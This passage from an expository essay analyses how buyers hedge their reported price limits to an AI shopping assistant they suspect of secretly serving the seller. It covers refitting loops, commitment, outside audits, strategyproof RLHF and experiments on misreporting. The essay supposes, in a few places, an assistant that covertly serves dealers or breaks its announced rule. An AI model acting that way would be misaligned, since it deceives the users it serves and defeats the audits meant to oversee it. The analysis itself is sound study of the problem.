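The total is 36 if she says 3, 32 if 5, 31.5 if 6, 32 if 7, and 36 if 9, so her best answer is still 6. The added 3 increases the harm from every answer by the same amount, so it doesn't change how much she gains by lowering her answer by another thousand. The assistant adds 3 to her 6 and gets 9, and the regress stops at once.

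This outcome is bad for her if the assistant does serve the seller, because she bears a penalty of 4.5 for shading and the assistant still learns her limit. But she can't do better by being candid on her own, because if she said 9, the assistant would take her limit to be 12.

The result depends on the penalty for shading rising faster the further she moves from the truth. If each extra thousand added the same small penalty, she would keep lowering her answer as far as she could. The result also depends on the assistant having the right figure for distrust. If everyone's distrust were really 4, every estimate would be 1 too low, although this error would not grow from round to round.

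### If distrust varies from buyer to buyer

When buyers differ in how much they distrust the assistant, it can't correct each buyer's answer by the right amount. Frankel and Kartik point out that in their model, manipulation destroys information only because people respond to incentives by different amounts. If everyone responded equally, the data would reveal their values exactly, however much weight was placed on the data.

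Suppose that limits and distrust are unrelated, that limits have a variance of 1, and that distrust has a variance of s. If buyers expect their answers to have a weight of w, each one reports

r = v − w × d.

The assistant now refits its weight. This requires a sample of buyers whose true limits it has somehow learned. The best straight-line prediction of limits from answers has a slope equal to the covariance of the two divided by the variance of the answers. The covariance is 1, because distrust is unrelated to limits and only the v in each answer contributes. The variance of the answers is 1 + s × w². The new weight is therefore

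new weight = 1 / (1 + s × w²).

Frankel and Kartik's formula reduces to this when the two characteristics are unrelated. Distrust lowers answers, while gaming in their examples usually raises them, but this difference doesn't affect the result because the calculation squares w and uses only the variance of distrust.

Let distrust vary as much as limits do, so that s is 1, and let the assistant start by giving answers full weight.

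| Weight that buyers expect | Variance of their answers | Weight after refitting |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 1.25 | 0.8 |
| 0.8 | 1.64 | 0.61 |
| 0.61 | 1.37 | 0.73 |
| 0.73 | 1.53 | 0.65 |

The weight swings up and down because each refit changes the answers. At a high weight, buyers shade a lot, which makes their answers less informative, so the assistant lowers the weight. Buyers then shade less, their answers become more informative, and the assistant raises the weight again. The swings shrink until the weight settles at 0.68, where 1/(1 + 0.68²) is again 0.68. At this fixed point, neither the buyers nor the assistant can do better given what the other is doing.

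The answers explain a share 1/(1 + s × w²) of the variance in limits. At the fixed point that share equals the weight, so the answers explain 68% of the variance and leave 32% unexplained. This is still a large improvement on giving answers full weight. Even if the assistant added back the average hedge, full weight would leave an average squared error of 1, which is no better than assuming that every buyer has the average limit.

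The remaining errors follow a pattern. Suppose again that limits average 10 and distrust averages 3. At a weight of 0.68, the average answer is about 8. The assistant starts with an estimate of 10 and adds 0.68 for every thousand by which an answer exceeds that average. Three buyers who all have a limit of 9 then get quite different estimates.

| Distrust | Answer | Estimated limit |
|---|---|---|
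| 1 | 8.3 | 10.2 |
| 3 | 7.0 | 9.3 |
| 5 | 5.6 | 8.4 |

The most trusting of the three gives the frankest answer, and the assistant overestimates her limit the most. Because other people hedge, it assumes that her 8.3 is an understatement and that she can spend more. If the assistant is honest, it will show her cars she can't afford, and if it serves the seller, it will ask her for too much.

A correlation between spending limits and distrust can change where the regress ends. Frankel and Kartik prove that there is only one fixed point with a positive weight if limits and distrust are unrelated, or if buyers with more to spend distrust the assistant less. If buyers with more to spend distrust it more, there may be several, and the assistant's final weight could then depend on where it started. There are three in one extreme example, where limits and distrust rise almost perfectly together.

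Learning about the correction may also change how much people distrust the assistant. If it raised everyone's distrust by the same amount, the assistant could add back a larger average hedge without losing accuracy. But if it raised some buyers' distrust much more than others', s would rise and the answers would become less informative.

A fixed point can also describe a whole market. Frankel and Kartik note that when many decision-makers compete, each has to make the best use of the data as it stands or fall behind. A small assistant can hardly change how buyers answer assistants in general, so it would fit its weight to their existing habits. A large one could gain by committing to a lower weight, as the next section discusses.

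### When refitting never settles

Whether the weight settles depends on s. The same formula shows what happens to a small error in the weight. Near the fixed point w*, each refit multiplies the error by the slope of the formula, which is

−2s × w* / (1 + s × w*²)² = −2s × w*³ = −2 × (1 − w*).

The first step uses the equation w* = 1/(1 + s × w*²), and the last uses the same equation rearranged as s × w*³ = 1 − w*. When s is 1, the slope is about −0.64, so each refit removes about a third of the error and reverses its sign. Errors shrink as long as w* is above one-half, and w* equals one-half when s is 4.

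Above 4, the weight ends up jumping between two values. Call them a and b. Each must produce the other, so

a × (1 + s × b²) = 1 and b × (1 + s × a²) = 1.

Subtracting one equation from the other gives (a − b) × (1 − s × a × b) = 0. If a and b differ, their product must be 1/s, and substituting this into either equation shows that they add up to 1. Two different numbers that add up to 1 have a product below one-quarter, so such a pair exists only if s is above 4. Below 4, the weight therefore settles from any starting point.

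At s = 9, where the standard deviation of distrust is three times that of limits, the weight alternates between 0.87 and 0.13. When the weight is 0.13, buyers answer fairly candidly, so the assistant treats their answers as reliable and raises the weight to 0.87. Buyers then shade heavily. In the rounds at 0.87, the assistant's average squared error is about 5.2, even if it gets the average hedge right. Its error would be 1 if it ignored the answers.

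The value of s also depends on the stakes, so it can be large even when the variance of distrust is less than four times that of limits. Doubling the stakes doubles every hedge, which has the same effect as multiplying s by 4. If s is 1.5 when an assistant helps people buy bicycles, its weight settles, but it could cycle when the same people buy cars. Hedges would also double if people felt half as uneasy about misleading a machine as about misleading a person.

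The assistant can avoid the cycle by changing its weight more gradually. If it moves only halfway to the refitted value each time, the weight at s = 9 goes from 1 to 0.55, 0.41 and 0.40, and stays there. But this doesn't make buyers more candid. At a weight of 0.40, the answers still leave about 60% of the variance in limits unexplained.

*Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) studies the same kind of loop for predictive models in general. When people react to a prediction, their reaction changes the data for the next version of the model. In Hardt's basic model, each new version is a fixed part plus a multiple of the previous version. The fixed part comes from something the model can't influence, such as the quality of a video. Hardt proves that a strong enough penalty on large predictions makes retraining settle, however strongly people react. The penalty also shifts the point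 where retraining settles, but the point without the penalty can be calculated from the shifted one, except at the exact reaction strength where no such point exists.

Hardt also shows how to skip most of the rounds. In the basic model, each change is a constant multiple of the one before, so three successive versions are enough to calculate the resting point. The car assistant's first three weights were 1, 0.5 and 0.8. The changes are −0.5 and +0.3, so the multiple is −0.6. The fixed part is 0.5 + 0.6 × 1 = 1.1, and the resting point is 1.1/1.6, or about 0.69, close to the true 0.68. The match isn't exact because the refitting formula for the car buyers is a curve, not a straight line. At s = 9, the shortcut gives 0.53, but the true resting point is 0.40. The shortcut can also fail if people's reactions change between versions, as they might after a news story about the assistant.

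The car example has only one number to fit, but a real assistant would have to fit how it interprets many kinds of report at once. In *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction*, Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) show that this can be far harder. They use a single number, ρ, that combines how strongly people react to a change in the model, how strongly the model's errors depend on the data, and how sharply those errors single out one best model. When ρ is below 1, repeated refitting converges. When ρ is only slightly above 1, finding a fixed point to high precision is in general as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player gains by deviating alone. Computer scientists know no efficient method for that problem.

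The difficulty remains even when errors are squared and people react in proportion to the model. Anagnostides and colleagues also prove that, in the worst case, any method based on refitting needs exponentially many refits. They caution that using a stronger penalty to force convergence, such as one on large predictions, may eliminate the meaningful fixed points. These results concern the hardest cases, and an assistant's actual problem may be much easier. Still, a developer can't assume that enough rounds of refitting will produce a stable correction.

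### Bidders who teach the seller the wrong lesson

In Frankel and Kartik's model, buyers take the weight as given. This is reasonable if an assistant fits the weight to thousands of people, because one buyer's answer hardly affects the result. People have another reason to shade their reports when the learner uses each person's own past reports. *How to Manipulate Truthful Prior-dependent Mechanisms?* (Tang and Zeng, 2016) examines this in auctions where the seller uses each bidder's earlier bids to decide how to sell the next object.

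The two bidders in the earlier example have values spread evenly between 0 and 1. A seller that knows this sets a minimum price of 0.5, and the winner pays that or the other bid, whichever is higher. A bidder who cares only about the current auction should bid exactly what the object is worth to him. On average, the seller earns 5/12 and each bidder makes a profit of 1/12.

Now suppose the seller has to learn the distribution of values from past bids. If one bidder is honest and the other always bids almost nothing, the seller concludes that the object is worth almost nothing to the low bidder. To maximise revenue, the seller then sells to the honest bidder only if that bidder offers at least about 0.5, and otherwise sells to the low bidder. The low bidder wins half the time and pays almost nothing, so his average profit triples from 1/12 to 1/4.

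Both bidders can do this. Tang and Zeng find an equilibrium in which each bids as though his values were spread evenly between 1/4 and 1/2. A bidder with value v bids 1/4 + v/4, so someone who values the object at 0.6 bids 0.4. The seller sees a consistent record and sets a minimum price of 1/4, which every bid meets. The seller's average revenue falls from 5/12 to 1/3, and each bidder's profit doubles to 1/6.

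A seller that set no minimum price and learned nothing from past bids would also earn 1/3, because bidders would have no reason to hide their values. The seller that did learn from past bids therefore gained no revenue by doing so. Tang and Zeng prove that truthful bidding returns whenever a truthful auction's rules don't depend on what the seller has learned. The method described earlier for working back from bids to values doesn't solve the seller's problem, because it assumes bidders care only about the current auction.

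The bidders' shading raises the combined gains of seller and bidders from 7/12 to 2/3, because the honest version of the auction sometimes leaves the object unsold, while in the shaded version the bidder who values it more always gets it. Hedging can also protect people when the learner is an opponent. The car buyer who hedges with an honest assistant gets worse advice and no such benefit.

A shopping assistant that remembers its user is in a similar position to this seller. If it estimates her limits from her own history, she has reason to shade her answers even about trivial purchases, because they will affect its estimate when she buys a car. Her answers to low-stakes questions are then unreliable from the start, even if the assistant never announces a correction. If it learns its correction from other buyers instead, she has reason to shade an answer only when the answer itself matters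 to her.

Tang and Zeng assume that bidders are more disciplined than most shoppers. The bidders keep up a false pattern until they convince the seller, and they need to know how each other's true values are distributed to calculate the equilibrium. Tang and Zeng suggest that bidders might instead find the pattern gradually, by adjusting their bids and seeing which ones earn them more.

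## Changing how reports are used so that people hedge less

The methods so far take people's hedging as given and try to correct for it. An assistant can also change how it uses people's answers, so that they have less reason to hedge.

### Using answers less than looks best

When limits and distrust each had a variance of 1, an assistant that kept refitting its weight settled at 0.68, with an average squared error of 0.318. Frankel and Kartik prove that the assistant would do better to fix a lower weight in advance and keep to it. Economists call such a binding rule a commitment.

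Two things make the estimate wrong. First, the assistant starts from the average limit and moves by only w, the weight, for each thousand by which the buyer's limit differs from it. It therefore misses a share 1 − w of the difference. Second, it mistakes some of her distrust for a low limit. She shades by w times her distrust, and the assistant then multiplies her answer by w, so each unit of unusual distrust shifts the estimate by w². Since limits and distrust are unrelated and both variances are 1,

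average squared error = (1 − w)² + w⁴.

The error is smallest, at 0.289, when 2w³ = 1 − w, which gives a weight of 0.59. Frankel and Kartik explain the gain by splitting the error into the part that would remain even if the assistant read the answers as well as possible, and the part the assistant adds by using a weight that doesn't fit the answers best.

| Weight | Error the answers can't remove | Error from a poorly fitting weight | Total |
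|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.59 | 0.258 | 0.031 | 0.289 |
| 0.68 | 0.318 | 0 | 0.318 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

The weight fits perfectly at 0.68, so lowering it slightly adds almost nothing to the second part. But it immediately reduces the first part, because buyers shade less.

Committing to a weight brings a modest gain. If limits and distrust are unrelated, the best weight is never more than about a fifth below the fixed point. But committing also keeps the weight from swinging. When the variance of distrust was nine times that of limits, refitting could make the weight alternate between 0.87 and 0.13 forever. An assistant that committed to a weight of one-third would have an error of 0.56, compared with 0.60 at the fixed point, which refitting might never reach.

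Commitment can matter much more when buyers with higher limits also distrust the assistant more. Suppose each extra thousand in a buyer's limit comes with an extra 0.25 of distrust. At a weight of 2, the assistant doubles the differences between answers. A buyer whose limit is one thousand higher then shades by an extra 0.5, so her answer is only 0.5 higher, and doubling that difference gives the right estimate. At a weight of 4, she would shade by an extra 1, so all buyers would give the same answer. Frankel and Kartik show that in an extreme case very close to this one, the only fixed point is almost as bad as ignoring the answers, while the best commitment is almost perfect.

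The result assumes that the assistant's only goal is to estimate limits accurately. If it also aims to spare buyers the effort and unease of shading, the best weight is even lower. If its main goal were to measure their distrust, it should raise the weight, because distrust explains more of the variation in answers when those answers carry more weight.

### The temptation to break the promise

Once buyers have adapted to a weight of 0.59, the weight that best fits their answers is 1/(1 + 0.59²), or 0.74. The assistant could reduce its error from 0.289 to 0.258 by switching to that weight after buyers have answered. Later buyers who learned of the switch would shade their answers more, and further refitting would bring the weight back to the fixed point.

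An honest assistant faces this temptation too, because giving the buyer's answer more weight would, on average, help it find her a better car. To keep its promise, it has to serve her slightly worse so that later buyers will be more candid.

### Promises from an assistant that people doubt

Frankel and Kartik assume that people see the rule and respond to it. But a buyer who doubts that the assistant is honest has no more reason to believe its promise about how much weight it will give the buyer's report.

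Let b be the weight that buyers believe in, while w is the one the assistant uses. They shade by b times their distrust, so the error becomes

(1 − w)² + w² × b².

If buyers ignore the promise and act as if the weight were 1, a committed weight of 0.59 gives an error of 0.516. Without a promise, the assistant could use a weight of one-half, which is best for such heavily shaded answers, and get a slightly lower error of 0.5.

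The loss is small, and it becomes a gain if buyers believe the commitment even slightly. Suppose every buyer assigns the same probability to the commitment being genuine and expects their report to get full weight if it isn't. The commitment then reduces the error once that probability is above about 6%, and at 50% the error falls to 0.39.

But the buyers who distrust the assistant most will probably believe the promise least. Suppose three buyers have distrust of 1, 3 and 5. Without a promise, they expect the assistant to give their answers full weight, so they shade them by 1, 3 and 5. With a promise, if the first buyer believes it, the second gives it an even chance and the third dismisses it, they shade by about 0.6, 2.4 and 5. None of them shades more than before, but the variance of their hedges rises from 2.7 to 3.3, and the assistant learns less when hedges vary more. A promise that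 only trusting people believe can therefore make the answers less informative than no promise would.

### Promises that outsiders can check

A promise is easier to believe if someone other than the assistant can tell when it has been broken. *Structural Complexities of Matching Mechanisms* (2022) precisely defines such a check for procedures that assign applicants to institutions. The authority publishes one message, and each applicant combines it with her own application to work out her place and run a test. If the assignment is correct, some message passes everyone's test. If it is wrong, at least one applicant's test fails. *Verifiable affirmative action in school admissions* (2025) adds that students should be able to verify their assignments with a consistent rule they can easily understand. For instance, if a district publishes the lowest priority each school admitted, a family turned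 away despite having a higher priority knows something went wrong.

A car buyer can't run a test like this, because she sees the cars and prices she is offered but not the assistant's estimate of her limit. An auditor could do it for her by sending the assistant pairs of simulated buyers who differ only in the limit they state, and measuring how far the offers move. This is easier if the assistant uses a simple rule. Frankel and Kartik note in slides on their result that more complicated rules could typically be more accurate, but that rules with a single fixed weight are easier to verify and commit to. But the buyer has to trust the auditor, and an audit covers only the version of the assistant the auditor tested. It would also miss a company that kept the answers and sold them to dealers a month later.

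Restrictions on data use can address her fear more directly. Suppose the assistant collects binding price quotes from dealers before it asks for her price limit, and shows her the dated quotes. Her answer can no longer raise those prices, however much weight the assistant gives it. The assistant could still hide the cheaper cars after hearing a high limit, so she would need to see every quote. But then she could choose a car herself without stating a limit.

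Storing answers where the assistant can't link them to anyone would protect her too, but the assistant then couldn't use her answer to help her. It could still use the pooled answers to correct other people's. Suppose 1,000 buyers answer an unlinkable survey. Changing one answer moves the average by only a thousandth as much, so buyers have almost no reason to shade. Their limits average 10, with a variance of 1. Buyers who answer the assistant directly, at a weight of 0.68, average 8, with a variance of 1.47. If the two groups are alike, the average hedge is 2, so the average distrust is 2/0.68, or about 3. Dividing the extra variance of 0.47 by 0.68² gives a variance of distrust of about 1. The assistant can use these estimates to correct direct answers without knowing any one buyer's true limit.

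Unlinkable answers make fraud easier, however. Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022) argue in *Strategyproof Learning* that learning safely from users' data requires signed data from known users, because fake accounts can otherwise flood a system. A car dealer could fill an anonymous survey with fake answers that give high limits. The survey would need a way to confirm that each respondent is a real buyer without recording that person's identity.

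Another option is for the buyer's own phone to add a random amount to her answer before the assistant sees it. With enough noise, the best-fitting weight becomes 0.59, so the assistant has no reason to use a higher one. She can rely on this because the assistant never receives her exact answer. But the noise needs a variance of about 0.35, which raises the error to 0.41, compared with 0.318 at the fixed point without noise. The noise is therefore worth adding only if buyers would otherwise shade their answers far more than the assistant's real weight justifies.

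Frankel and Kartik also mention work by Ball on an intermediary that combines several kinds of data into one score and commits to the formula. The decision-maker can then use the score as it likes. If each buyer gave only one answer, this wouldn't keep the weight on that answer low, because the assistant could rescale the score. With several kinds of data, such as stated limits and the cars people turn down, the assistant would see only the combined score and couldn't separate out the data that the intermediary had given less weight.

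### Labellers who compete over one model

Computer scientists have also looked for strategyproof procedures, in which nobody can gain by misreporting, whatever others do. Kleine Buening and colleagues study whether RLHF can be strategyproof when several people with different wishes train a single model.

Existing methods can reward labellers for misreporting what they value, as an example adapted from earlier work shows. Two labellers judge a chatbot's answers. One values only brevity and the other only warmth. Answer A has 0.5 units of each quality, and answer B has 0.75 units of brevity and no warmth. A method that adds up the labellers' scores gives A 1 and B 0.75, so it picks A. Now suppose the first labeller pretends to dislike warmth as much as he likes brevity. His score for A drops from 0.5 to 0, and B wins by 0.75 to 0.5. He gets 0.75 units of brevity instead of 0.5, and the other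 labeller gets no warmth.

Their own method first uses each labeller's comparisons to estimate how much that person values each feature of an answer, with a margin of uncertainty around every estimate. It then takes the median across labellers for each feature. Finally, it picks the policy (the model's way of responding) that does best under the least favourable medians within those margins.

Using the median request instead of the average discourages exaggeration. The three colleagues' thermostat would then stay at 19 degrees whatever the one who wanted 22 asked for. But the average of their true wishes is 20, so using the median keeps his exaggeration from working partly by leaving out how much he minds the cold.

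Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that some loss of this kind is unavoidable. In the worst case, any fully strategyproof method with k labellers delivers at most 1/k of the best achievable average benefit, even with unlimited data. They show this by turning the training problem into a vote. The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem says that a strategyproof voting rule must either follow one fixed voter or choose between two fixed options. If ten labellers want quite different things and the model follows one of them, the other nine may get no benefit.

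The median method does better than this worst case because it is only approximately strategyproof and assumes that the model can combine the features of its answers freely. The most a labeller can gain by misreporting then shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons each person makes, so four times as many comparisons halve it, provided they cover the full range of policies that false reports might produce. The loss in policy quality has two parts. One shrinks as labellers join, because the median of a large group comes close to its average, though that would not happen in a big office where two-thirds want 19 degrees and one-third want 22. The other part grows with the number of labellers, so if their number doubles, each must make four times as many comparisons to keep it steady.

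None of this addresses the car buyer's problem. Kleine Buening and colleagues study labellers who compete over a shared policy, not one user who fears that the system is misaligned. With a single labeller, the median is just her own estimate, and the method's guarantee matches that of ordinary RLHF. Their proof that honesty benefits labellers assumes that the learner will carry out the announced procedure, which is what a distrustful user doubts. Farhadkhani and colleagues make a similar assumption. Their system limits how much each person can influence a shared model, and the strategic users they consider want to sway that model or other users' models.

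According to Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, every strategyproof procedure offers each participant a menu of possible model behaviours that depends only on what the others reported, and gives her the item she likes best according to her own report. She can't change the menu by lying, so she may as well tell the truth. One example is a random dictatorship, which picks a participant at random and follows that person's report. The dated price quotes put the car buyer in a similar position, since her answer can't change what is on the list. She can see the list, whereas labellers usually have to trust the learner's description of their menu.

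### Misreporting when nobody can gain from it

Many people misreport even when a procedure is strategyproof and they trust whoever runs it. The clearest evidence comes from deferred acceptance, a school assignment system in which families can't gain by misranking schools.

*An Experimental Investigation of Preference Misrepresentation in the Residency Match* (Rees-Jones and Skowronek, 2018) tested 1,714 American medical students just after they had applied for hospital training posts through a system of this kind. The students ranked five imaginary hospitals under the same rules. A place at the best one paid a $50 gift card and a place at the worst paid $7.50, so everybody should have ranked them by value, but 23.3% did not. Those students earned $18.20 on average, while the others earned $22.80. Part of that gap arose because students with low assigned test scores both misreported more and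 earned less.

Distrust of the organiser can't explain most of this, since 97.3% of the students trusted it to run the procedure honestly. Too few distrusted it for the study to show whether distrust made misreporting more likely. Students who had taken advice from the organiser's website were 12 percentage points more likely to rank the hospitals correctly, but they may have been more careful to begin with.

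Misreporting also occurs when real places are at stake. Che and colleagues report that 19% of applicants to Israeli graduate programmes in psychology left out a place with a scholarship or ranked it below the same place without one. In Hungary, 17% of university applicants made a similar mistake, and 17% of applicants for American hospital posts admitted to misreporting. Most such mistakes are harmless because the applicants were unlikely to get the places involved. Only 4% of the Hungarians who made one would have ended up with a different place if they had corrected it.

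Parents do much worse on a stricter test. Freer, Klein and Ortega (2026), in *Experimental School Choice with Parents*, had British parents compete in groups of 18 for places at seven imaginary schools, with £55 for a place at the one they were told to value most. Under deferred acceptance, only 26% ranked all seven in the true order. The rates were similar, 29% and 23%, under two procedures that reward some misreports. Deferred acceptance, which is strategyproof, therefore made parents no more truthful, but misreports changed the payoffs of only 13% of parents, compared with 27% and 47% under the other two.

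Simple confusion about the rules doesn't seem to be the main cause, because 88% of the parents passed a quiz on them. Parents also rarely ranked another school above a favourite that was certain to admit them, which was the most obvious mistake. People who did better on a reasoning test misreported more, though among the medical students they misreported less. Che and colleagues list other explanations, including a dislike of rejection. Someone who leaves a school off her list to avoid being turned down may be acting on a real preference about the list itself.

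People can understand how a procedure works without knowing that honesty is safe. In *Describing Deferred Acceptance and Strategyproofness to Participants*, Gonczarowski, Heffetz and colleagues (2024) gave 542 people one of five explanations. Of those who learned the traditional description of the steps, 76% worked out an outcome correctly on their first attempt. But they scored only 56% on a test of whether misreporting could help, close to the 54% scored by people who had learned almost nothing. A description in terms of menus raised the score to 71% but had little effect on behaviour. People ranked prizes truthfully in 59% of rounds with the menu description and 48% with almost no information. Those who scored above roughly 75–80% on the test mostly ranked truthfully in 80–100% of rounds, so a good explanation may work only for people who fully grasp it.

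An assistant that removes every reason to shade should therefore still expect some wrong answers, and it shouldn't attribute them to distrust. If a buyer knows that her answer has no weight, the car formula predicts that she will say 9 however much she distrusts the assistant. If she says 7 anyway, the assistant can't infer anything about her distrust from the missing 2, or use the formula to correct her answer.

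The same problem affects the unlinkable survey. If 23% of respondents understated their limits by 2 for no good reason, the survey average would be about 0.5 too low. The assistant would then underestimate the average hedge by the same amount, and its corrected estimates would be too low for buyers in general, including those who answered the survey truthfully.
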